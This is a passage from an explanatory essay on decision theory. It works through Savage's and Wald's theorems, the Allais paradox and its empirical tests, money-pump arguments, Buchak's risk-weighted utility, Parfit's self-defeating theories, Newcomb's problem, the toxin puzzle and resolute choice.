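where s ranges over the states and f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s. When there are infinitely many states, an integral takes the place of the sum. Savage's axioms include completeness, transitivity and a close relative of independence, so doubts about those carry over. They also entail that utility has an upper limit.

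The prize must also be worth the same in every state. Suppose the walker thinks rain more likely than not but would rather win an ice cream if it stays dry, because ice cream is nicer in the sun. We would wrongly infer that they expect a dry day. We can't rule out this kind of mistake by looking at choices alone. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.6 and values a dollar equally in any weather will bet exactly like someone who gives it 0.5 and values a dollar one and a half times as much in the rain.

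We could avoid the problem by treating "ice cream in the sun" and "ice cream in the rain" as different outcomes. But Savage's axioms require preferences among all combinations of states and outcomes, including impossible acts such as one that gives the walker ice cream in the sun if it rains. It is hard to see what preferring one such act to another would mean, or why someone without such a preference would be irrational.

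### Wald's theorem

Unlike these two theorems, the statistician Abraham Wald's *complete class theorem*, from the 1940s, refers to dominated strategies. It concerns someone who makes an observation and then acts, without knowing the state of the world.

The walker who hears a forecast before setting out has four strategies. Suppose the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not it is going to rain. Instead of utilities, statisticians usually work with losses, which are better the smaller they are. Let getting wet be a loss of 10, carrying the umbrella a loss of 5, and being dry and unburdened a loss of 0. If it rains, a walker who follows the forecast has a 0.8 chance of carrying the umbrella and a 0.2 chance of getting wet, for an expected loss of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6. The full table is:

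| Strategy | Expected loss if it rains | Expected loss if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Never take it | 10 | 0 |
| Follow the forecast | 6 | 1 |
| Do the opposite | 9 | 4 |

Doing the opposite of the forecast is dominated, since following the forecast is better in both columns. None of the other three strategies is dominated. Let p be the walker's probability of rain before hearing the forecast. Always taking the umbrella has an expected loss of 5, never taking it has 10p, and following the forecast has 1 + 5p. Never taking it is best if p is below 0.2, following the forecast is best if p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and always taking it is best if p is above 0.8. Doing the opposite has an expected loss of 4 + 5p, which is 3 more than following the forecast, so it is never best.

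Wald's theorem generalises this result. In a problem with finitely many states, observations and actions, where people may also choose between strategies at random, a strategy is undominated if and only if it minimises expected loss for some set of probabilities that are all above zero, one for each state. The proof is much like the one for Alice's fruit. We plot the strategies by their losses in each state and draw a line that separates them from everything that would be better. The slope of the line gives the probabilities, just as it gave the prices of fruit.

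*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes this theorem as the real argument for weighting utilities by probabilities. Unlike the other theorems, it derives weights for the states from dominance alone. But we had to assume the losses at the start, and the theorem doesn't justify treating carrying an umbrella as exactly half as bad as getting wet. To justify that number, we would have to ask the walker which gambles they would accept, as we did with the hiker, and we would then need axioms like von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

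We also averaged the losses over the forecast's errors to get the 6 in the table. A walker who cared only about the worst outcome would have written 10 instead, since the forecast may be wrong. So the theorem assumes that people should judge options by expected loss when they know the chances, and extends this to states whose chances they don't know. *There are no coherence theorems* adds that the theorem assumes their preferences are complete and transitive.

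The theorem doesn't require the probabilities to fit the evidence, either. Suppose a walker judges each strategy by the larger of its two figures in the table and picks the strategy for which that figure is smallest. The walker will always take the umbrella. This strategy is undominated, and someone who thought the chance of rain was at least 0.8 would also choose it, but the walker would choose it even in a desert, where rain is unlikely.

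## The independence axiom and attitudes to risk

Most people are less cautious than a walker who takes an umbrella into the desert in case it rains, but many are still cautious in a way that also violates independence. Their preference between two options depends on something the options have in common. The best-known examples come from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published them in 1953 as an objection to expected utility theory.

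### Allais's choices

Suppose someone will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets, and your choices determine what each ticket pays you. You first choose between a sure $1 million and a mixed gamble. You then choose separately between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1M | $1M | $1M |
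| Mixed gamble | nothing | $5M | $1M |
| 11 per cent chance of $1M | $1M | $1M | nothing |
| 10 per cent chance of $5M | nothing | $5M | nothing |

Many people take the sure million because they don't want to risk ending up with nothing. In the other choice they will probably get nothing anyway, so they give up one percentage point of probability for a prize five times as large.

No utility function fits both choices. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Someone who maximises expected utility prefers the sure million only if

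u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0)

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

The same person prefers the 10 per cent chance of $5 million only if

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)

Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1)

This contradicts the earlier result, whatever the three utilities are.

Expected utility theory is compatible with caution. Suppose getting nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of only 1.05. The mixed gamble then has an expected utility of 0.995, so the sure million is better. The 11 per cent chance of $1 million is also better than the 10 per cent chance of $5 million, because its expected utility is 0.11 rather than 0.105. Someone this cautious should therefore take the safer option both times, while someone bold enough to prefer the mixed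 gamble should also prefer the 10 per cent chance of $5 million.

### How common is the pattern?

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported a version with smaller, hypothetical prizes. Of 72 people, 82 per cent preferred 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But 83 per cent preferred a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of 2,400.

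In a simpler test, Kahneman and Tversky found that 80 per cent of 95 people preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. When they divided both chances by four, 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Economists call this reversal the *common ratio effect*. It also violates independence, because each new gamble is equivalent to a one-in-four chance of getting the corresponding original option.

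Random errors can produce a similar pattern even if people otherwise maximise expected utility. Suppose 80 per cent of such people take the sure 3,000. Cutting the chances to a quarter also cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter, so errors change the choice more often. If the errors follow a bell curve, only about 58 per cent will now choose the chance of 3,000. McGranaghan and colleagues raised this problem in 2024. They asked people to value the gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic common ratio effect.

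Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, defend a stricter test based on choices. Random errors can bring a majority of 80 per cent down towards a half but not below it, so the test requires the majority to reverse. Kahneman and Tversky's result passes, because only 35 per cent chose the chance of 3,000. An earlier survey found evidence consistent with the effect in 78 per cent of 143 experiments. By the stricter test, 41 per cent show the effect and 7 per cent show the reverse. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also argue that valuations are a poor test, because under some assumptions about errors, people who maximise expected utility could give almost any average valuations.

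But when they applied their test to McGranaghan and colleagues' own data, they found the effect and its reverse equally often, each in 10 per cent of cases. They think that earlier researchers mostly used prizes and chances that make switching tempting, and that the effect fades outside that range. So the pattern is probably more than noise, but it doesn't appear in every risky choice. Dembo and colleagues had people divide a budget among assets with known chances, and found that for most subjects the usual rivals to expected utility theory could explain little more than the theory itself.

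People depart from the theory in another way when they don't know the chances. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they went by probabilities, they would have to think red more likely than black in the first choice and less likely in the second. Yellow loses both bets in the first choice and wins both in the second, so by independence it should not affect whether they favour red or black. In Dembo and colleagues' experiment with unknown chances, 29 per cent of subjects came within a tenth of their budget of maximising expected utility. This rose to 50 per cent when the researchers judged each subject by whichever of two looser theories fitted that subject better.

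### The sure-thing principle

These findings don't show whether people who make the common choices are irrational. Savage thought they are, and an example from *The Foundations of Statistics* illustrates why. A businessman is deciding whether to buy a property, and thinks the result of the next presidential election matters. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. Savage concludes that the businessman should buy now, although he doesn't know who will win. Savage called the rule behind this conclusion the *sure-thing principle*, and used it informally to motivate several of his axioms.

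The same reasoning applies to the tickets. If the ticket is between 12 and 100, you get the same prize whichever option you choose, so those tickets give you no reason to prefer either. If the ticket is between 1 and 11, both of Allais's choices offer you either $1 million for certain or a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Your preference in each choice should therefore depend only on which of these you prefer. Savage admitted that he had made the common choices when he first met the problem. After setting out the prizes by ticket, he changed his mind and preferred the 11 per cent chance of $1 million.

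Someone who makes the common choices can reply that every ticket pays with the sure million, an advantage you miss if you compare the options one ticket at a time. We often value things in combination, as Alice did when she wanted a mixture of apples and oranges. But Alice can eat an apple and an orange together, whereas only one ticket will be drawn, so a defender of independence will say that a prize you don't get cannot improve the one you do. The other side can answer that you choose before the draw, when every ticket is still possible, and you may then care about how the prizes are spread across the tickets.

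The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2023) gives an argument from regret for independence. Suppose you prefer M to L and N to K, but you prefer a coin toss between L and K to a coin toss between M and N. If you choose the toss between L and K, you will wish you had chosen the other toss however the coin lands, and would pay a small fee to switch. Pruss finds this fairly convincing, although he thinks independence is false.

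### The switch

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky turns the same idea into a series of offers, using gambles like Allais's. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. You show them a switch with settings A and B and explain that you will toss a coin in a minute. If it lands heads, they get nothing. If it lands tails, they get $1 million with the switch at A, or a 90 per cent chance of $5 million with the switch at B.

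The switch starts at A, which gives them a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. They prefer the 45 per cent chance of $5 million, so they pay a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, they now have a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. They would rather have $1 million for certain, so they pay another penny to move the switch back. They have then spent two pennies, and the switch is back where it started. If the coin lands heads, they have wasted one penny. Either way, they would have done better to leave the switch alone.

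The trader can't repeat this as easily as with circular preferences. In *Money pumping*, Stuart Armstrong calls it a "weak" money pump, because the coin has landed by the end and the trader needs a new lottery to start again.

The argument also fails against someone who thinks ahead. Someone who knows they will move the switch back after tails can see that moving it to B will not get them the 45 per cent chance of $5 million. They would be paying for the 50 per cent chance of $1 million they already have, so they leave the switch at A and lose nothing. Armstrong notes that people who violate independence can protect themselves by looking ahead in this way.

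### A pump that allows for foresight

Gustafsson describes a pump that works on people who do think ahead. In terms of the switch, suppose it starts at B, so the person already has the 45 per cent chance of $5 million. They know that the trader will make these offers:

1. Before the toss, they can pay a penny to have the switch locked at B.
2. If they refuse and the coin lands tails, they can move the switch to A for free.

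After tails, they would move the switch to A, because they prefer the certain million. Refusing to pay the penny would therefore leave them with a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. They prefer the 45 per cent chance of $5 million, even after paying a penny, so they pay. But they could have kept that chance for free by refusing both offers.

This argument needs much the same premises as the Upfront Money Pump, including the premise about looking forward, which someone who keeps to a plan might reject. It doesn't assume that preferences are complete or transitive.

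It doesn't cover every violation of independence, though. Suppose someone prefers the certain million to the 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but is indifferent between the 50 per cent chance of $1 million and the 45 per cent chance of $5 million. They then have no reason to pay for the lock. To criticise them, Gustafsson reduces the certain prize slightly, say to $999,000, so that they still prefer it to the 90 per cent chance of $5 million. They should prefer a 50 per cent chance of $1 million to a 50 per cent chance of $999,000, so by transitivity they should prefer the 45 per cent chance of $5 million to the 50 per cent chance of $999,000. The pump now works with the smaller prize.

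This extra step needs transitivity, completeness and a principle of dominance. The expected utility theorem requires the stronger version of independence, so it needs these premises too. Gustafsson had already stressed in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that different versions of the axiom need different defences.

Another of Gustafsson's pumps uses only the two preferences that Allais described. A coin toss will give someone the 11 per cent chance of $1 million if it lands heads, or the mixed gamble if it lands tails. After the toss, the trader will offer to exchange what they have for the option they prefer, for $2. They would pay for the 10 per cent chance of $5 million after heads, or for the sure million after tails. Before the toss, their overall chances are these:

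| | $5M | $1M | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the exchange | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| With the exchange, before the $2 charge | 5% | 50% | 45% |

The exchange makes no difference to their overall chances and costs them $2. So if, before the toss, the trader offers to cancel the later exchange for $1, they should agree. They have then paid a dollar to keep a gamble they could have kept for free by refusing every offer. The pump depends on people preferring to lose $1 rather than $2 when the chances are otherwise the same, and even very cautious people can accept that. The same kind of pump works on people with Ellsberg's preferences.

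### Buchak's theory

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that the common choices can be rational. On her theory, people need more than utilities and probabilities to choose between gambles. They also have to decide how much a chance of something better is worth compared with a guarantee of something worse.

She represents this attitude with a function r, which gives a weight to each probability. It rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If a prospect's outcomes have utilities u₁ to uₙ, from worst to best, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its *risk-weighted expected utility* is

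REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

We start with the utility of the worst outcome, since the person is sure to do at least that well. For each better outcome, we add the improvement in utility over the outcome just below it, multiplied by the weight r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of that improvement.

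Suppose someone has this second function, and nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Allais's options then have these values:

| | Calculation | REU | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed gamble | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| 11 per cent chance of $1M | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| 10 per cent chance of $5M | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

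This person makes the common choices. In both cases, the riskier option adds a 10 per cent chance of a further unit of utility, worth 0.01, but lowers their chance of getting at least $1 million by one percentage point. Going from 100 to 99 per cent loses them 0.0199, which is more than 0.01, so they reject the riskier option. Going from 11 to 10 per cent loses them only 0.0021, so they take it.

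John Quiggin (1982) and Tversky and Kahneman (1992) used similar formulas to describe how people actually choose. Buchak claims that it can be rational to choose this way. Instrumental rationality requires us to take good means to our ends, but a gamble is a means that may lead to any of several ends. Two people can agree on how good each outcome is and how likely it is, and still disagree about whether to give up a guarantee for a chance of something better. On her view, their ends and beliefs don't settle the question, so each may settle it in their own way.

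The second hiker's utility for the lake had to be 0.7, although he would enjoy it only half as much as the summit. Buchak can instead give the lake a utility of 0.5 and represent the hiker's caution separately. If r(p) = p², he needs a 0.71 chance of the summit before he will give up the lake, since 0.71² is about 0.5.

Expected utility theory can represent the same choice with a utility of 0.7, so this description of him, though attractive, isn't yet an argument against independence. The theories disagree only when someone is more cautious in one choice than in another, as in Allais's example. Buchak also keeps dominance, the principle that making a better outcome more likely at the expense of a worse one always improves a prospect. Because her theory gives each event a single probability, it doesn't allow Ellsberg's preferences.

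### Paying to avoid an offer

Gustafsson's pump works on someone who follows Buchak's theory. Suppose the person with r(p) = p² will receive $1 million whichever ticket is drawn. A trader tells them that if the ticket is between 1 and 11, they can then exchange the million for a 10/11 chance of $5 million. They would accept, because that chance is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the million is worth only 1. They foresee that this exchange would turn their sure million into the mixed gamble, which is worth 0.9901. They would therefore pay the trader not to make the offer, even though they could keep the whole million by declining it.

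With the same numbers, they would refuse free evidence. Suppose they have to choose between the sure million and the mixed gamble, and can first find out whether the ticket is between 1 and 11. If they don't look, they take the sure million, which is worth 1. If they look, they will choose the gamble when the ticket is between 1 and 11, and when it is above 11 both options pay $1 million. Looking therefore gives them the same prospect as the mixed gamble, which is worth 0.9901, so they prefer not to look. By Good's theorem, someone who maximises expected utility would never have this reason to refuse.

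Buchak accepts that cautious people may sometimes refuse free evidence. Here, looking would lead the person to take a one-in-a-hundred risk of ending up with nothing. They don't want to take that risk now, but they would if they looked, when they would know more and have the same goals and attitude to risk. Neth's point that expected utility maximisers can also refuse evidence doesn't help much, because it concerns people who doubt that they will update properly. This person expects to learn something true and respond to it correctly, and still doesn't want to look.

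This counts against the theory but doesn't refute it by itself, because someone can insist that the spread of prizes before the draw is what matters to them. They then have to explain why the choice they would make with less information should take priority over the one they would make with more.

### An attack on independence and the replies

*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong on 8 March 2026, compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before discovering that consistent geometries could do without it. Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that independence follows if people carry out their plans and consider only what is still possible when making each choice. The essay accepts this, but proposes that people keep to their plans and also consider what is no longer possible, which would let them violate independence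 without losing money.

The author also argues that the common choices are sensible because people should consider all the risks they face together, so they can gamble if they have a large safety net but should be careful if they don't. As a commenter pointed out, this gets Allais's choices backwards. People play safe in the first choice, where tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million, and gamble in the second, where those tickets pay nothing. Buchak's theory explains these choices better because it gives a lot of weight to losing a guarantee.

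Another of the author's examples is Peters and Gell-Mann's method of evaluating gambles by how fast they make wealth grow. The author claims that someone who uses this method violates independence but can't be exploited. A commenter replied that such a person would choose exactly as if they had logarithmic utility, which satisfies independence. The author correctly answered that the two differ when gains and losses add to wealth instead of multiplying it. Suppose someone with $100 has an even chance of ending up with $160 or $50. With logarithmic utility they would refuse, because the gamble is only as good as having about $89. With Peters and Gell-Mann's method they would accept if the gain and loss are treated as additive, because the average outcome is $105.

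But the method would give the logarithmic answer if the same gain and loss were multiplicative. It can therefore give different values to two gambles with the same probabilities of the same final wealth, depending on how the wealth arises. If people care how the wealth arises, the description of the outcomes should include it. Otherwise, the method values equivalent gambles differently, which is a more basic problem than violating independence.

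Elliott Thornley objected to the essay's claim that people who violate independence can avoid money pumps just by predicting their own later choices. They can still pay for what they could have kept for free, as with the locked switch, and the author added a correction. Thornley also argued that Allais's choices may not violate independence. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million may be bitterly disappointing, which makes it a worse outcome than getting nothing when you never expected much, so the two should have different utilities.

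*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) formalizes a related idea by letting utility depend on both what happened and what would have happened under the other option. Preferences like those in the choice between 3,000 and 4,000 violate independence when outcomes are amounts of money, but they can satisfy it when outcomes are described in this richer way.

The essay's author replies that this makes independence impossible to violate, since we can explain away any choice by adding some feeling to the outcome. But we can't add whatever we like, because an outcome should include only what the person actually cares about, and we can sometimes check what that is. One commenter suggested replacing the prizes with donations to a charity and never telling the person choosing how much the charity received, so that they could not be disappointed by the result. Nobody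 in the discussion knew of such an experiment, though one reader said they would still make the common choices.

Yudkowsky accepts that feelings of certainty can matter, and that certainty helps people make plans. But the person at the switch has only a minute before the toss, which is too short for useful planning. If they care more about that minute of comfort than about the extra chance of $5 million, he cannot say that their goal is wrong, though he asks them to consider whether they really do care more about the comfort. On his figures, they should take the 90 per cent chance of $5 million if the extra $4 million would improve their life by at least a ninth as much as the first million.

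## Plans, commitments and self-defeating rationality

The person who paid a penny to have the switch locked at B could have kept the penny by deciding to leave the switch alone and then doing so. They paid because they expected that, if the coin landed tails, they would act on the preference they had by then. If rational people always act on their preferences at the time, being rational seems to have cost this person a penny they would rather have kept.

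In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asks when a theory defeats the aims that it gives people. He distinguishes these cases:

| | One person | A group |
|---|---|---|
| Indirectly self-defeating | Someone who tries to achieve the aims achieves them less well | People who all try to achieve the aims achieve them less well |
| Directly self-defeating | Someone who successfully follows the theory achieves their aims less well than if they had not | If everyone successfully follows the theory, each person's aims fare worse than if nobody had |

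A person follows a theory successfully when they do whichever of the acts available to them best achieves the theory's aims. Parfit's main example is the self-interest theory, on which each person's aim is for their own life to go as well as possible, but his definitions apply to other aims too.

### The stranded driver

A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver for miles stops, and he promises her a large reward if she takes him home. He has no money with him, so he can only pay her once they arrive. But he never does anything he believes will be worse for him, and once he is home, paying will be worse for him. He knows, then, that he won't pay. He can't lie convincingly, so she knows it too and leaves him in the desert for the night.

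Suppose getting home is worth $1,000 to the hitchhiker and the reward he promises the driver is $200. If she could trust him to pay, he would end up $800 better off. She can't, so he gets nothing. He can't solve the problem by deciding to pay, because nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do.

Most people can lie a little. Suppose she would detect a false promise with probability d and would always believe an honest one. A liar can then expect 1,000(1 − d), so being trustworthy is better only if d is more than 0.2. Parfit also has cases that don't depend on honesty. Kate, a writer, wants above all to write good books, and works until she is exhausted and depressed. She would be happier if she worked less, but she would work less only if she cared less about her books, and then her work would bore her.

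The stranded man never chooses an option that is worse for him than another available one. He ends up worse off because of his disposition to choose this way, so the self-interest theory is indirectly self-defeating in his case. Parfit denies that this refutes the theory. The theory implies that the man should make himself trustworthy if he can, so his night in the desert doesn't result from following its advice.

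If he does become trustworthy, he will pay the $200 when he gets home, and the theory still implies that paying is irrational. Parfit argues that acting on a motive can be irrational even when it is rational to acquire the motive and irrational to get rid of it. He gives an example based on the work of Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane, and begs the robber to kill the children he loves. Threats are now useless, so the robber can only flee. It was rational for the man to take the drug, and it would have been irrational to take an antidote while the robber was still there, but what he did under the drug's influence was still irrational.

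Changing one's disposition may also be harder than Parfit allows. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* objects that people who fail to achieve a theory's aims by acting on it may, for the same reason, fail to achieve them by trying to adopt the dispositions it recommends. For example, a man who becomes trustworthy only because it benefits him may stop being trustworthy once he is home and it no longer does.

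### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The self-interest theory can be directly self-defeating for a group. The police question two prisoners separately about a joint crime, and neither prisoner's choice will affect the other's. In Parfit's version, they face these sentences:

| | The other confesses | The other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | 10 years each | you go free, the other gets 12 years |
| Stay silent | you get 12 years, the other goes free | 2 years each |

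In the prisoner's dilemma, confessing saves each prisoner two years whatever the other does. But because both succeed in doing what is best for themselves, they each serve ten years instead of the two they would have served if both had stayed silent.

The same problem can arise for people who aren't selfish. Parfit describes two parents who cannot communicate, each of whom can save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a greater harm. If each saves their own child, both children suffer the greater harm. The problem arises because the parents have different aims. If the prisoners shared the aim of keeping their combined sentence as short as possible, each would stay silent, since this shortens it by eight years whatever the other does.

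Such dilemmas are common in larger groups. Each fisherman may catch more by fishing harder, but if everyone fishes harder, they all catch less. Governments can change the options, for example by setting quotas and fining people who exceed them. People can also change themselves, by becoming more altruistic, or trustworthy enough to make agreements and keep them. If the same two people expect to face each other again, confessing may no longer be better even for someone selfish, because it may affect what the other does next time.

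Parfit argues that the self-interest theory succeeds by its own standard, even though both prisoners do better if both stay silent than if both follow the theory. The theory is about what each person should do, and each prisoner who stays silent does worse for himself than he could have done. But if the prisoners were choosing a rule for both of them to follow, self-interest would lead them to vote for silence.

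The same thing can happen to one person over time. Decision theorists usually judge a choice by the person's preferences when they make it, and these may change. The self-interest theory can't be directly self-defeating in this way, because it gives a person the same aim throughout life. Suppose a carpenter cares each day only about that day's work. Leaving the tools out saves ten minutes today but wastes twenty tomorrow. Each day, leaving them out best serves that day's aim, but a carpenter who always does so loses ten minutes a day from the second day on. Parfit says that his own untidiness has this effect. He gives the same answer as for the prisoners, that a theory about what to do at each time can succeed at each time even if the person does worse over the years. A carpenter who cares today about tomorrow's work will put the tools away.

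### Newcomb's problem

The prisoners cannot influence each other, but one's choice may still be evidence of what the other will do. Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence should affect the choice. Their main test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

A predictor has again put $1 million in a closed box only if she predicted that you would leave behind the open box, which contains $1,000. This time you can't look inside the closed box before choosing, and you know that her predictions are right 90 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make.

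| | The million is there | The closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Evidential* expected utility weights each state by its probability given the choice:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) u(a, s)

Here u(a, s) is the utility of choosing a when the state is s. If we count each dollar as one unit of utility, taking only the closed box is worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000. Taking both is worth 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000. An evidential theorist therefore takes one box, and would do so whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

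*Causal* expected utility uses states that the choice doesn't influence, and gives them the same probabilities whichever option we are considering:

U(a) = Σ P(s) u(a, s)

If q is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. A causal theorist therefore takes both, whatever q is.

Lewis argues in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem. Suppose the prisoners are so alike that each thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the other will make the same choice. A prisoner can then expect 3 years if he stays silent (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12) and 9 years if he confesses (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0). Evidential decision theory therefore recommends silence, and two such prisoners who follow it will serve two years each. Causal decision theory recommends confessing, because it shortens a prisoner's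 sentence by two years whatever the other has done.

### Why aren't you rich?

People who take only the closed box leave with $900,000 on average, compared with $101,000 for people who take both. *Riches and Rationality* describes an imaginary conversation in which Chloe, a contestant who took both boxes, tells another contestant, Erica, that she would have had another $1,000 if she had done the same. Erica agrees, but asks why Chloe isn't rich if she is so clever.

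Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the standard causal reply in 1978. The predictor usually puts $1 million in front of people like Erica and nothing in front of people like Chloe, so we can't judge their choices by comparing their winnings. If both women had faced boxes with the same contents, Chloe would have left with $1,000 more. Lewis likewise says in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that the chooser has no choice between taking the million and leaving it.

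Evidential theorists need a similar reply when both boxes are made of glass. You can then see whether the million is there, so your choice gives you no further evidence about it, and evidential and causal theory both recommend taking both boxes. But the predictor will usually give the million to people who would leave the visible $1,000 behind. These people get richer than evidential theorists, so evidential theorists can hardly argue that wealth is a sign of having chosen well. *Richness and rationality* (2018) states the objection as a complaint that causal theory leaves people foreseeably worse off, and also concludes that the objection doesn't settle the debate.

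The objection does show that causal theory is indirectly self-defeating in Parfit's sense. Suppose a causal theorist could take a pill before the prediction that would make them take only one box. By causal theory's own standard, the pill would be worth 900,000 − 101,000 = $799,000, because it would affect the prediction. After the prediction, taking it would only lose them $1,000. As with the driver who would gain by being trustworthy, the value of acquiring a disposition doesn't settle whether someone who has benefited from it should then act on it.

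### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka devised a case with no predictor. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day and do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You needn't actually drink it, and the money will be in your account hours before the time comes. If a day's illness is as bad as losing $5,000, the payoffs are these:

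| | Drink | Don't drink |
|---|---|---|
| You intended to at midnight | $995,000 | $1,000,000 |
| You did not | −$5,000 | $0 |

You know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon, drinking the toxin can only make things worse. So it seems that you can't intend to drink it, although you would gladly drink it for a million dollars. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, finds this puzzling because it is a simple intention to do something well within your power. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers agree that ordinary rational people couldn't form the intention just by deciding to. The prize is like the millionaire's reward for believing that the Earth is flat. The prize gives you a reason to want the intention but no reason to drink the toxin.

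David Gauthier thought that a rational person could form the intention and then drink. In his view, following through on a plan is rational if it leaves you better off than if you had never made the plan. Drinking leaves you with $995,000, and you would have had nothing if you had never planned to drink. By the same test, the stranded driver should pay, since he is $800 better off than if he had been someone who wouldn't pay. But someone whose threat has failed shouldn't carry it out if that would leave them worse off than if they had never made it.

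Levy's *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* argues that drinking the toxin doesn't become rational just because intending to drink it was. By the afternoon, you can no longer end up with nothing by abandoning the plan. You get the equivalent of $995,000 if you drink and $1 million if you don't, and you prefer the million. Gauthier could answer that people who reason like this never get the million. But the man with the robber in his house also gained from his disposition, and the actions it led to were still irrational.

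### Keeping to a plan

Edward McClennen proposed *resolute choice*, which means choosing a plan at the start and keeping to it, even where one would choose otherwise afresh. A resolute person doesn't need to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory to avoid money pumps. Take Mr S, whose preferences among the three posts run in a circle. He has the full professorship and plans to refuse every offer:

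| Offer | If he looks ahead without a plan | If he is resolute |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $25 to keep the full post | accepts, because he expects to end up with the associate post otherwise | refuses |
| Exchange the full post for the associate post | would accept, to avoid ending up with the assistant post | refuses |
| Exchange the full post for the assistant post | would accept | refuses, although he prefers the assistant post |
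| What he ends up with | full post, less $25 | full post |

He acts against a preference only at the last offer. When he is offered the associate post, he expects that refusing will let him keep the full post, which he prefers.

The victim of any money pump pays for something they could have kept by refusing every offer, and refusing every offer is always one of the available plans. A person can therefore avoid this loss by comparing whole plans at the start, rejecting any that amount to paying for what another plan gives for free, and keeping to the plan they choose. This works even if their preferences violate transitivity or independence.

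Gustafsson replies that this defence stops looking plausible once we ask how a resolute person manages to refuse the last offer. He examines several answers.

### Acting against a preference

The simplest answer, which Gustafsson attributes to Gauthier and Buchak, is that Mr S prefers the assistant post and refuses it anyway. Gustafsson objects that this is irrational, because the descriptions of the outcomes already include everything Mr S cares about. If he still prefers the assistant post, he has no reason to refuse it.

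Gauthier's test gives the best defence of keeping to the plan. If Mr S keeps to it, he gets the full post for free, whereas without the plan he would have paid $25 for it. Michael Bratman replies, and Gustafsson agrees, that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no reason to follow it now. The department head can no longer charge the $25, and Mr S must choose between two posts, one of which he prefers.

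The defence of resolution is weaker for Mr S than for the person with the switch. Mr S preferred the assistant post to the full one even when he made his plan, so at the last offer he is refusing something he has wanted all along. The person with the switch wanted, before the toss, to leave it at B even after tails, so keeping to the plan carries out a preference they had about that choice. Someone who thinks that preferences before the toss should govern choices after it can therefore defend resolution in the switch case without defending it for Mr S. But they must still explain why the earlier preference should override the later one.

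### Changing one's preferences

McClennen also suggested that a resolute person comes to prefer following the plan. Once Mr S has adopted it, he prefers the full post to both of the others, so he isn't tempted to abandon the plan. Gustafsson counts this as a victory for the money-pump argument, because Mr S escapes the pump by giving up his circular preferences.

A defender can say that Mr S gives up his circular preferences only while he is dealing with the department head. A person who can adjust their circular preferences when someone threatens to exploit them loses nothing by having those preferences the rest of the time. This is a good reply if the question is whether circular preferences do any harm in practice.

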